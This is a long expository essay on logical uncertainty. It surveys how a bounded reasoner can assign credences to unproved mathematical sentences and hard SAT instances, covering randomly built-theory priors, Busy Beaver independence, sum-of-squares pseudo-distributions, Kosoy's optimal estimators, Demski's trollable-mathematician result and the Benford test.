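An agent that has checked a trillion even numbers without finding a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture should presumably be more confident in it than before. We might impose a weaker condition than Gaifman's, that the agent's credence in each true Pi-1 sentence tends to 1 as the examples accumulate. In a 2014 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski show that, given some plausible coherence properties, an agent that meets this condition ends up with arbitrarily low credences in some short, true Pi-2 sentences.

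A Pi-2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", where a finite computation settles each A(x, y). One example is the twin prime conjecture, the claim that for every number x there is a pair of twin primes above x.

We can derive the result with a sentence about the agent itself. Suppose a program revises its credences in stages, they are coherent in the limit, and its credence in every true Pi-1 sentence tends to 1. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence G that PA proves to be equivalent to this:

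For every stage n, there is a later stage at which the agent's credence in G is below 0.01.

Let G be the sentence "the agent's credence in G falls below 0.01 infinitely often." G is a Pi-2 sentence, and it is not much longer than the agent's code. Suppose G is false. Then for some stage n, "after stage n, the credence in G is never below 0.01" is a true Pi-1 sentence, so the agent's credence in it tends to 1. But this sentence implies that G is false, so the credence in G tends to 0 and must fall below 0.01 after stage n, which is a contradiction. G is therefore true, so the agent's credence in G falls below 0.01 infinitely often, and if that credence converges, its limit is at most 0.01. The same argument works with any other positive number in place of 0.01.

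No agent can meet the demand if all its credences settle and are fully coherent once settled. Suppose a machine could answer any question about halting. It could find the settled credences to within any margin by asking whether the estimates ever again move by more than that margin. It could then use them to build a complete theory sentence by sentence, as before, and if the agent met the demand, this theory would include every true Pi-1 sentence. But the argument about program D also applies to machines of this kind, because the theory would contain every fact about halting that D relied on. So no such theory exists, and an agent with coherent settled credences must permanently doubt some true general law.

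### Credences from randomly built theories

Demski proposed in 2012 that an agent's credence in a sentence should be the chance that a randomly built theory contains it. The process draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and adds each one that is consistent with the theory so far. If it runs forever, it produces a complete theory. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post on a later version of the idea, Demski's credences are coherent and a program can approximate them.

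Suppose each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain independent sentence and the same chance of producing its negation. Either could be drawn first, so the credence in the sentence is at least one in a million and at most 999,999 in a million. The exact value also depends on every other sentence that would decide this one if drawn earlier. If PA can't prove Goldbach's conjecture, "there is a counterexample" stays consistent with any number of successful checks. That sentence therefore always has some minimum chance of entering the theory, so examples alone can't make the agent's credence in the conjecture approach 1.

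Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the later version, which draws random programs instead of sentences, is inductively coherent. Each program prints a list of sentences, and the process adds the whole list to the theory if it is consistent with the sentences already there. A single draw can therefore add an infinite set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a related scheme by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano. It goes through the possible axioms in order, skips any that the theory already settles, and chooses at random between each remaining axiom and its negation. If the choice is a fair coin flip, the first independent sentence has a credence of exactly 0.5. Later credences depend on the order of the list. Let A and B be two sentences with no logical connection to each other or to the axioms. If A comes first, its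 credence is 0.5. If "A and B" comes before A, the first flip makes "A and B" true half the time, which makes A true as well. Otherwise A is still open, and a second flip makes it true half the time, so its credence is 0.75. Nothing in mathematics favours either order, so a bettor who used this scheme would be relying on an arbitrary choice.

Marcus Hutter and his co-authors start from Gaifman's condition in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Their credences cover a higher-order logic, in which "for every" can range over properties and functions as well as objects. Once the axioms of arithmetic have credence 1, the condition forces each independent sentence of arithmetic to have credence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Hutter's agent is therefore certain that PA is consistent, while Demski's always keeps some doubt. However, *Logical Induction* reports, based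 on Sawin and Demski's work, that no program can approximate Hutter's credences even in the limit.

In 2013, Christiano and three co-authors instead aimed to let an agent reason about its own credences. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that a language containing its own truth predicate runs into the liar paradox, which they avoid by giving sentences probabilities in place of truth values. Their main requirement is that whenever the credence in a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the agent is certain that it does. This fixes the credence in certain sentences about credences, though not in "PA is consistent". One such sentence, H, is equivalent to "the credence in H is below 0.3". If the credence were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so its credence in H would be 1. If it were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that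 too, so its credence in H would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the credence must be exactly 0.3. The agent can know this credence to within any margin, but it can't be certain of the exact value.

The three approaches disagree most about sentences like "PA is consistent", whose truth is not seriously disputed but which PA cannot prove. Demski's approach is the closest to something a machine could use, but it gives only estimates with no known margin of error. The market-based method in *Logical Induction* also keeps the limiting price of an independent sentence strictly between 0 and 1.

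### How short an independent sentence can be

The sentence G contains the agent's whole program, and "PA is consistent" is long in the language of arithmetic. But independent sentences can also be quite short claims about whether a machine halts. A Turing machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, following a table with two entries for each of its states. We can design one that starts on a blank tape, checks every proof in ZFC, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. ZFC can't prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency. It also can't prove that the machine halts, unless it proves falsehoods about arithmetic.

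In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit Turing machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. It had nearly 8,000 states. Stefan O'Rear then built a machine that halts only if set theory is inconsistent and eventually reduced it to 748 states, and Johannes Riebel reached 745 in 2023. By mid-2025 the record was 643 or fewer. Each entry in the table of a 643-state machine needs 12 bits: one for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move, and ten for the next state. The whole table takes less than two kilobytes, about as much as a page of text.

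A coherent agent can be badly wrong about whether a machine halts. Aaronson gives the example of ZFC plus the claim that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, and an agent could coherently give it credence 1. The agent would then be certain that a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and halts only if it finds one, will halt, when it never does.

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(643). If it proved that the value was k, it could also prove, by a finite calculation, that the machine above is still running after k steps. ZFC would then have proved that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent.

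There are about 17 trillion tables for a five-state machine. In 2024 an online collaboration finished a computer-checked proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870, which means every five-state machine either halts within that many steps or provably runs forever. Nobody has done this for six states. One six-state machine, found in 2022, halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below, so no computer could confirm that it halts by running it. Others may never halt, and deciding whether one of them, called Antihydra, halts is a problem much like the Collatz conjecture.

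So the smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 643 states. Nobody knows whether any of the problems mathematicians care about most, such as P versus NP or the Riemann hypothesis, is also independent of the usual axioms. Aaronson noted in 2018 that this was still open.

### Whether credences in unresolvable sentences are any use

Suppose someone sells an agent a ticket that pays $1 if the 643-state machine never halts. If ZFC is consistent, the agent should win, but no amount of running the machine will show this, so the seller never has to pay.

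Independence weakens the betting argument for coherence, which assumes that a ticket on a sentence and a ticket on its negation are together worth $1. If tickets pay only when somebody produces a proof, and no proof exists either way, the pair is worth nothing. An agent could then have credences of 0.2 in the sentence and 0.3 in its negation, and nobody could exploit the fact that they add up to less than 1.

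Some people go further and argue that credences in unresolvable sentences have no practical use. Physics appears to be computable. If it is, then whenever ignorance of mathematics makes us unsure what will happen in the world, some computation would remove the doubt, even if it is too long to run in practice. For example, an eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted message could in principle try every key. The designer of the code needs to know only whether a program below a certain size can break keys of the length people actually use, and a finite though enormous search would settle that. No such search would settle whether a fast method exists for keys of every length, but the designer doesn't need to know this. If agents gave credences only to questions that a finite computation can settle, there might also be methods with useful guarantees on their speed, which are impossible for arithmetic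 as a whole.

The main reply is that general facts help us answer particular questions faster. Suppose an agent has to bet on the first digit of the number of ways to arrange 100 objects. It could count the arrangements one at a time and never finish. Or it could use the general fact that n objects have n! arrangements, multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and find that the first digit is 9. An agent that refused to think about general facts would lose money to one that did.

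But the agent could have used only the statement about 100 objects, which a finite count would settle. The general fact also has a proof, so the agent can rely on it without intermediate credence. The example shows that agents need to reason with general sentences, but not that they need credences in unresolvable ones. An agent could instead estimate how likely a sentence is to have a proof of reasonable length, since a finite search would settle whether it does. However, people often judge whether a proof exists by first judging whether the sentence is true.

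A general claim that nobody has proved is a better example for the reply. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. An agent with a credence of 0.95 in the hypothesis should have at least that credence in the test's answer on any particular number, and a bet on that answer would settle. The sceptic can still replace the hypothesis with a bounded claim, such as "the test makes no mistakes on numbers below 10^300". A finite computation would check this claim, and bets on it are enough for any practical purpose. But nobody can run that computation, and most of the evidence for the bounded claim is evidence for the hypothesis, so an agent pricing the bet still has to judge how likely the hypothesis is.

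A proof that a sentence is independent of PA can also settle whether some sentences are true. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, PA can refute it by checking a counterexample. A proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would therefore show that there is no counterexample, and anyone who accepted the proof could pay out on the conjecture at once. The same is true of every Pi-1 sentence, but not of Pi-2 sentences such as the twin prime conjecture. If there is a largest pair of twin primes, a finite calculation might not show that it is the largest, so a proof of independence would leave the bet open.

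## What theorems say about hard satisfiability instances

Trying every assignment always settles whether a formula is satisfiable, so the uncomputability results for arithmetic don't apply here. A program can also compute coherent credences for propositional formulas, such as by giving each formula the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. The formula (p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r) is true under two of its eight assignments, so its credence would be 0.25. For a formula with 300 variables, the program would have to check 2^300 assignments.

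### Coherence in polynomial time

Coherence requires credence 0 in every unsatisfiable formula. If an agent also has positive credence in every satisfiable formula, anyone can solve SAT by checking whether the agent's credence in a given formula is 0. Such an agent can compute its credences in polynomial time only if P = NP.

An agent can be coherent and fast if it is dogmatic. Suppose it is certain that every variable is false. It can then evaluate any formula quickly, and its credences of 0 and 1 obey the laws of probability. But it gives credence 0 to the formula "p", even though that formula is satisfiable.

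Less dogmatic agents face a general obstacle, because we can use coherent credences to find satisfying assignments. Suppose an agent has positive credence in a formula F. Coherence requires it to have positive credence in "F and p" or in "F and not p" as well. We keep a formula with positive credence and repeat the step with the next variable. After the last variable, the agent has positive credence in F combined with a complete assignment, so that assignment must satisfy F. In the three-clause example, "F and p" has credence 1/8, adding q brings it to 0, adding "not q" leaves it at 1/8, and the procedure ends with p true, q false and r true. The procedure needs only two credences per variable, so a fast coherent agent can have positive credence only in formulas that it could quickly solve. If P and NP differ, it must give some satisfiable formulas credence 0.

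Allowing small errors makes the task much easier. An agent can draw 10,000 random assignments and report the fraction that satisfy the formula. This estimate is within 0.01 of the exact fraction about 95% of the time, however many variables there are. But it doesn't help with hard formulas. If a formula has 300 variables and one satisfying assignment, the exact fraction is 2^-300, and the agent will almost certainly report 0, as it would for a contradiction. If a reliable friend then says that the formula is true, the agent can't update, because it would have to divide by 0. Requiring each credence to be within a factor of two of the exact fraction would bring back the original difficulty, since only 0 is within a factor of two of 0.

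We could instead judge credences by their accuracy. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that this is trivial if we look at an agent's worst result. Under squared error, an agent that gives every formula a credence of 0.5 always has an error of 0.25. An agent with a smaller worst-case error must be on the correct side of 0.5 for every formula, so it has solved SAT.

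MacFie cites a 2007 theorem by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma, which implies that, unless P = NP, for any polynomial-time program that prices tickets on SAT instances, some polynomial-time trader can make more than a fixed profit at infinitely many formula lengths. In outline, the claim that the program fails on some satisfiable formula of a given length has a short certificate, so the trader can write the claim as a new formula and run the program on it. Either the program's output lets the trader find a formula on which the program fails, or the program fails on the new formula. The theorem concerns formulas that a trader has chosen to make the program fail, and an agent may never meet one in ordinary use.

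### Checking a list of credences

A finite list of formulas with a credence for each is coherent if some probability distribution over truth assignments produces all the credences. An agent could check its existing credences for mistakes by testing whether they are coherent. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A list with one formula, at credence 1, is coherent exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so checking lists is at least as hard as SAT.

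The certificate for a coherent list is a set of assignments with weights. A list of m credences never needs more than m + 1 assignments, so the certificate is short. Take the five clauses that together form the contradiction from earlier:

(p or q), (not p or r), (not q or not r), (q or not r), (not q or r)

Every assignment makes at least one of the five clauses false, so the five credences can't add up to more than 4. Credences of 0.9 in each clause are therefore incoherent. Credences of 0.8 are coherent, because five assignments each make a different clause false and the other four true, and a weight of 1/5 on each assignment gives every clause credence 0.8. An agent with these credences can be coherent only if it gives credence 0 to the conjunction of the clauses.

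A richer language makes these checks harder. In *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025) studied a logic that can also express what an agent knows or what an action might lead to. They proved that deciding whether given statements in this logic imply another is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

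### The length of refutations

A satisfying assignment is always short, but a refutation can be far longer. Resolution is a proof method with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A resolution refutation applies this rule until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The earlier refutation of the five clauses takes five steps in resolution. The first step derives "not r" from (not q or not r) and (q or not r).

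Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi studied random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable, set high enough that nearly all the formulas are unsatisfiable. In 1988 they showed that as the number of variables n grows, almost all of these formulas need resolution refutations with at least (1 + ε)^n steps, for some fixed ε above 0. Most modern SAT solvers reason in a way that resolution can imitate, so they can't quickly confirm that a large formula of this kind is unsatisfiable. The theorem describes how the number of steps grows but doesn't give a useful minimum for any particular formula size.

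Other proof systems might do better. Even if NP and coNP differ, each system might lack short proofs for different tautologies. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (Krajíček 2026) gives a simplified proof of a stronger result by Rahul Ilango from 2025, that a single family of tautologies is hard for every proof system. The family comes from circuits that turn k bits into k + 1 bits. There are twice as many strings of k + 1 bits as inputs, so at least half of these strings are never outputs. For a suitable series of circuits, any given proof system has short proofs of "this string is not an output" in only finitely many cases. Even without a proof, an agent that knows nothing else about a string should have a credence of at least 0.5 that it is not an output.

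Ilango's result depends on Steven Rudich's demi-bit conjecture. The conjecture is that for some generator, no small circuit can recognise a sizeable share of the strings the generator never produces, even with well-chosen hints. Krajíček thinks we know too little about large circuits to call any such conjecture plausible, and suggests calling it "consistent" with present knowledge.

### A random formula with 1,000 variables

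To make a random 3-SAT formula, we choose three different variables at random for each clause and negate each of them with probability 1/2. A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, so any given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With 1,000 variables and 4.5 clauses per variable, there are 2^1000 assignments and 4,500 clauses. The expected number of satisfying assignments is:

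2^1000 × (7/8)^4500 ≈ 10^301 × 10^-261 = 10^40

Almost every such formula is unsatisfiable, although an agent that stopped here might feel sure that the formula is satisfiable. According to *A different type of pseudo* (2015), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, random 3-SAT formulas with many variables are almost always satisfiable below about 4.267 clauses per variable and almost never satisfiable above that ratio.

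The average number of solutions is misleading because a few formulas have an enormous number of them. If one formula in 10^20 had 10^60 solutions and the others had none, the average would still be 10^40.

Solutions to random formulas come in large groups. One example is a random formula with 1,000 variables and 4,500 three-part clauses, chosen from those that a fixed assignment satisfies. A clause pins a variable if that variable's part is the only true one. A true clause has seven equally likely patterns of true and false parts, and three of them have exactly one true part, so about 3/7 of the clauses, or 1,929, pin a variable. These clauses are spread over the variables at random and leave about 145 unpinned. We can flip any one of those 145 without making a clause false. Some can't be flipped together, but about 100 of them can be flipped in any combination, so a typical formula with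 this solution has at least 2^100 solutions, or about 10^30.

We get a more informative average by counting fewer solutions from each group, such as only those in which turning any one false variable true would break a clause. Every satisfiable formula has at least one of these, because we can start from any solution and keep turning variables true until no more can change. Their expected number is only about 10^6. In 2009, Josep Díaz and three co-authors refined this kind of count enough to prove that almost all large random formulas with at least 4.4898 clauses per variable are unsatisfiable, which just covers our example. Some heuristic counting methods also give wrong answers in this region, including belief propagation, which wrongly predicts solutions up to about 4.667 clauses per variable.

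At 6 clauses per variable, the expected number of solutions is about 10^-47, and the chance that a formula has any solution is no greater. An agent that knows how the formula was generated should therefore be almost certain, without reading it, that it is unsatisfiable. This argument relies entirely on the formula's origin, and it fails if somebody built the formula around a hidden solution.

### Feige's hypothesis

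A program that prints "unsatisfiable" for every formula would almost never be wrong about random formulas with 6 clauses per variable. A refutation algorithm must meet a stricter standard. It may answer "unsatisfiable" or "don't know", but it must never answer "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula, however unusual.

In 2002, Uriel Feige hypothesized that no polynomial-time refutation algorithm answers "unsatisfiable" for most random 3-SAT formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable, however large that number is. If he is right, a bounded agent can be almost certain that a typical formula of this kind is unsatisfiable but has no quick and reliable way to prove it.

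The hypothesis would imply that P and NP differ, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. Feige and Ofek (2006), in *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovász theta function*, call it an open question whether an efficient refutation algorithm exists. Refutation gets easier with more clauses. *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF* reports that algorithms can refute most formulas with at least c√n clauses per variable, for a large enough constant c, and that attempts to extend these techniques below √n (about 32 for 1,000 variables) had failed. According to the same paper, if the hypothesis is true, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best solution for certain optimisation problems, such as dividing a network into two equal halves with as few links as possible between them.

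Failed attempts to find an algorithm are weak evidence that none exists. *Truth vs Proof* (2012) reported a consensus for P ≠ NP but none for Feige's hypothesis. It also noted that direct experiments can't settle such questions, because nobody could test every circuit with 2^100 parts to see whether one solves 3-SAT on 10,000 variables.

### Pseudo-distributions

Suppose a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment and an agent can't find it. The agent might want to assign credence 0.6 to variable 7 being true in that assignment. *A different type of pseudo* explains why no ordinary probability distribution can represent this belief. The agent can easily see that each clause must be true, so it must give each clause probability 1. A distribution that does this gives no weight to assignments that break a clause, so all its weight falls on the one assignment the agent can't find.

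The post's solution is to describe beliefs by averages. A pseudo-distribution gives an average value to every simple function of the variables, and these averages must be consistent with everything an agent could deduce from the formula using a limited kind of proof. If we calculate the probabilities of whole assignments from these averages, some can be negative.

In the sum-of-squares version, each variable is 1 or -1 and the simple functions are polynomials of degree at most d. The averages must obey three rules, as well as respecting the formula:

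- The average of the constant 1 is 1.
- The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and multiplying a polynomial by a number multiplies its average by that number.
- The average of a squared polynomial is never negative, provided the square has degree at most d.

*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) describes sum-of-squares proofs as the dual objects of pseudo-distributions, and these proofs limit what a pseudo-distribution can assign. Raising the degree d allows longer deductions but takes more computing time, so d roughly measures the agent's power.

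For example, take three cards that are each red or black, and let x, y and z be 1 for red and -1 for black. The product xy is 1 if the first two cards match and -1 if they differ. At least one of the three pairs must match, so the sum xy + yz + zx can't be less than -1. With d = 2, an agent can use the fact that (x + y + z)², which equals 3 + 2(xy + yz + zx), is never negative. This proves only that the sum is at least -1.5. A pseudo-distribution can reach that bound, with each product averaging -0.5 and each pair differing with probability 3/4. All three cards would then match with probability -1/8, which is impossible. With d = 4, the agent can also square 1 + xy + yz + zx, which gives 4(1 + xy + yz + zx). Since this square can't be negative either, the sum is at least -1, its true minimum, and the impossible belief is ruled out.

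These credences allow a Dutch book. An agent with d = 2 would pay 74 cents for each of three tickets, each of which pays $1 if a particular pair differs. It would spend $2.22 and get back at most $2.

### Belief in solutions that don't exist

Random XOR systems produce the same effect on a much larger scale. An XOR equation fixes the product of three variables at 1 or -1. If we choose the variables and signs of enough equations at random, no assignment satisfies much more than half of them. In *SOS Lecture 3*, Barak explains a theorem that Dima Grigoriev proved and Grant Schoenebeck later rediscovered. By this theorem, many of these systems have a pseudo-distribution that satisfies every equation, even when d is a fixed fraction of the number of variables.

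Barak explains this with a character called Donald, who can work only with products of at most s variables. Suppose Donald knows that x7·x13·x22 = -1 and x22·x44·x60 = 1. He multiplies them, and x22 cancels because its square is 1, so x7·x13·x44·x60 = -1. He keeps combining equations as long as the result has at most s variables. Every product whose value he can't derive gets an average of 0, meaning 1 and -1 are equally likely. This construction fails only if Donald derives both 1 and -1 for the same product. He could then multiply the two results, cancel all the variables and get 1 = -1.

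Random equations overlap too little for Donald to reach that contradiction. In a suitable large system, any 100 equations contain at least 170 different variables. These equations have 300 places for variables, so at least 40 variables must appear exactly once. Those 40 can't cancel when Donald multiplies the equations. Larger sets, up to a certain size, leave even more variables. A contradiction has no variables left, so it must come from a very large set of equations. To reach it, Donald would have to form products with more than s variables along the way, which he can't handle. Barak also proves that the resulting averages obey the rule about squares.

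Schoenebeck noticed that the theorem carries over to 3-SAT. If an odd number of a clause's three parts are true, then at least one is true, so any pseudo-distribution that satisfies the XOR version of a random formula also satisfies the formula. Sum-of-squares proofs of any fixed degree therefore fail to refute most large random 3-SAT formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable. This supports Feige's hypothesis for one powerful class of algorithms. In *Explicit Lower Bounds Against Ω(n)-Rounds of Sum-of-Squares*, Hopkins and Lin (2022) constructed a specific, non-random family of XOR systems that is also hard for sum-of-squares methods up to a degree proportional to the number of variables.

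The XOR example undermines the claim that pseudo-distributions describe the best beliefs a bounded agent can have. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly shows that an XOR system has no solution. Barak's explanation is that sum-of-squares methods tolerate noise, so they can't distinguish a system whose equations can all be true at once from one where only nearly all of them can. Gaussian elimination stops working if even a few equations are wrong. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where none satisfies much more than half. Pseudo-distributions are therefore a better model of what a bounded agent can know about noisy problems than about problems with exact algebraic structure.

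In the essay *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak argues that bounded agents can't avoid beliefs about things that don't exist. An agent that can't tell whether a formula is satisfiable may still need a probability that the 17th variable is true in a satisfying assignment. Barak compares this to the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes.

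He proposes that such estimates should be quick to compute, respect easy deductions and be calibrated. Suppose someone has hidden a group of 91 points, all linked to one another, in a graph of 10,000 points. Before looking at the links, an agent should give each point a probability of 0.91% of belonging to the group. A point with slightly more links than average should get a slightly higher probability, and a point with fewer than 90 links can't belong. To be calibrated, the estimates must be right on average over many graphs made this way. An agent that ignored the links and always gave 0.91% would be calibrated, and so would an agent with unlimited time that always gave 0 or 1.

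Researchers also use pseudo-distributions to find real solutions. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the $n^{k/2}$ Threshold* (2025) deals with problems built around a hidden assignment, where each constraint involves k variables. For k = 3, the threshold in the title is n^1.5 constraints, or √n per variable, the same density at which the known refutation algorithms start to work. The method looks for the pseudo-distribution that best fits the constraints, and the proof connects the quality of that fit to agreement with the hidden assignment. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) uses pseudo-distributions for strong refutation, proving that no assignment satisfies much more than the expected share of the constraints. One step fixes the values of a limited number of groups of variables, after which other groups are, on average, almost independent.

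### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

A second account, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016; later version co-authored with Alexander Appel), defines the best belief by its accuracy. It begins with a bet on a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend offers 10 to 1 odds that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimated probability that it is prime to 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22%. At that probability, betting on prime is a good bet, but it loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

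Kosoy's definition applies to a class of questions together with a probability distribution over them for each size k. An estimator is a program that takes a question and prints a probability. Its error is the average squared distance between that probability and the truth. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q:

average error of P ≤ average error of Q + ε(k)

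Here ε(k) must shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k, although Kosoy also considers less strict versions. P can be inaccurate as long as no fast program is much more accurate.

Unlike the worst-case standard, this one can justify a credence of 0.5. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it can have a hard-core bit, which is a bit of the input that no fast program can guess from the output better than chance. An estimator that always prints 0.5 is optimal for that bit. For random 3-SAT with 6 clauses per variable, an estimator that always prints 0 is optimal, because almost every formula is unsatisfiable.

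Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, Kosoy proves that:

- They are calibrated, so among questions with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of yes-answers is approximately in that range.
- If two properties can't both hold, the sum of their estimates is an optimal estimate that one of them holds.
- Dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives an optimal estimate for L given M, provided M is not too rare.
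- Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average.

A stronger version of the last result covers Barak's unicorns. If it is hard enough to tell that a question lacks property M, the probability of L given M is well defined even for questions that don't have M.

Proving that an optimal estimator exists is harder. Kosoy proves that one exists for every problem, under one of the less strict versions of the definition, if the estimator can use a short advice string for each problem size. The string contains the best short program for that size, and finding it might take an enormous amount of computation or be impossible. The estimator needs no advice if another fast program can produce sample questions with estimates of their answers that are right on average. It then tests every program up to a certain length on the samples, picks the one with the smallest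 error and runs it on the new question. This is more a proof of existence than a practical method, since there are over a billion 30-bit programs.

Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. If a problem has effectively one question for each size, a program of fixed length can store the answer for any particular size. An optimal estimator would have to match every such program and so be almost perfect. If no fast program is almost perfect, there is no optimal estimator. MacFie makes a similar point about single questions, where the best answer is always the truth value.

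So Kosoy's theory can't give a credence for a single formula without a distribution that the formula came from. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent receives a purely random formula with 6 clauses per variable or one built around a hidden solution. Estimating the probability of satisfiability as 0 is now badly wrong half the time. If no fast program can distinguish the two kinds, 0.5 is the optimal estimate. But the simplest way to hide a solution is to discard every clause that the solution breaks, and this makes about 57% of the parts in the remaining clauses agree with the solution (an average of 12/7 out of 3 per clause). Variables therefore tend to appear more often with one sign than the other, and an agent that counts the signs can do better than 0.5.

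## An algorithm that prices unproved sentences

Kosoy's estimators need a probability distribution that the question was drawn from, and a mathematician thinking about arithmetic as a whole doesn't have one. She could instead start by assigning a credence to every sentence, then update by Bayes' rule whenever she learns of a proof. But in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems she sees can push her credences up and down at will without telling her anything false.

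### Trolling a mathematician

Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in the twin prime conjecture. A troll has calculated some remote binary digits of pi. She hasn't, so she treats each digit as a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with twin primes. One of the digits is 1, and the troll informs her of a theorem:

If the twin prime conjecture is true, then this digit is 1.

This is a theorem simply because the digit is 1. She trusts the troll's proof-checker and doesn't read the proof. Before the announcement, she had a credence of 1/4 that the conjecture is true and the digit is 1, 1/4 that the conjecture is true and the digit is 0, and 1/2 that the conjecture is false. The theorem rules out the second case. The other two keep their 1:2 ratio, so her credence in the conjecture falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

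Each further theorem of this kind halves the odds again. After ten, they are 1 to 1,024, and her credence is just under 0.001. The troll can then raise her credence with theorems such as "if this digit is 0, then the twin prime conjecture is true", again about digits that are 1. Each of these doubles the odds, so twenty of them bring her credence above 0.999. If she calculated all the digits herself, her credence would return to 1/2, but the troll could move on to other theorems.

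The troll can always find a theorem to use if her credences are computable, obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and are never 0 for a theorem. To lower her credence in a sentence x, the troll needs a theorem to which she gives a credence of at most 1/2 given x. Suppose there were none. Then, given x, her credence would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence PA refutes, since the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could use these credences to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. The earlier argument about program D shows that this is impossible, because D queries only sentences that PA proves or refutes, so a suitable theorem must exist.

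Scott Garrabrant supplied most of this version of the proof. Demski's main result is about a mathematician who updates on the fact that a sentence is provable, instead of on the sentence itself. She is almost as easy to manipulate. A troll can make her credence in some sentences swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, and can badly mislead her about sentences that she will later see proved or refuted. A follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches a reason to think that trolling takes little computing power. A troll with limited computing power may be unable to find theorems that halve the odds, but 22 theorems that each cut them by a tenth will reduce them about tenfold.

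Few mathematicians have to deal with trolls, so Demski is more worried that they might mislead themselves. Anyone who looks for proofs has to look in some order, and a bad order could mislead them the way a troll would.

### Eisenstat's prior

The mathematician's mistake is to ignore how she came to hear each theorem. If somebody shows you ten red balls from a pit, your conclusion should depend on whether they picked the balls at random. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that takes this into account.

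Eisenstat starts from Demski's randomly built theories, in which every sentence has some positive probability of being drawn. This version discards a draw only if it contradicts the earlier ones by simple reasoning with "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat's new idea is to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the mathematician will hear the sentences. When she hears a theorem, she updates on the fact that it was the next sentence drawn, which gives her more information than the theorem alone.

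Suppose the twin prime conjecture has a probability of 0.001 of being drawn and its negation 0.0005. As long as nothing she has heard settles the conjecture, either sentence could come next, so her credence in the conjecture stays between 0.001 and 0.9995, whichever theorems she has heard. Eisenstat also proves that her credences converge, and that their limits depend only on which sentences she eventually hears, not on their order. If she eventually hears every theorem of PA, the limits are coherent.

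These limits can be very wide. In a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a reader points out that the drawing probabilities add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have one above any given level, such as at most 100 with a probability of 0.01 or more. The guarantee therefore doesn't stop a troll from swinging the mathematician's credence in almost any other sentence between 0.01 and 0.99.

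Eisenstat's prior is also little help to an agent that has to bet on a remote digit of pi, because its construction doesn't ensure that the credence in "this decimal digit is a 7" is close to one in ten while the digit is unknown.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues proposed a test for credences of this kind in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), a year before *Logical Induction*. The test uses the sequence 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on. The first number is 3³, or 27. The second is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

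All these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 start with a 1. This is an instance of Benford's law, which gives the leading digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). An agent with no time to calculate the digit should therefore have a credence of about 0.301 that a late number in the series starts with a 1. A program passes the test if it answers within a set time limit and its credences approach log₁₀ 2 as the series goes on.

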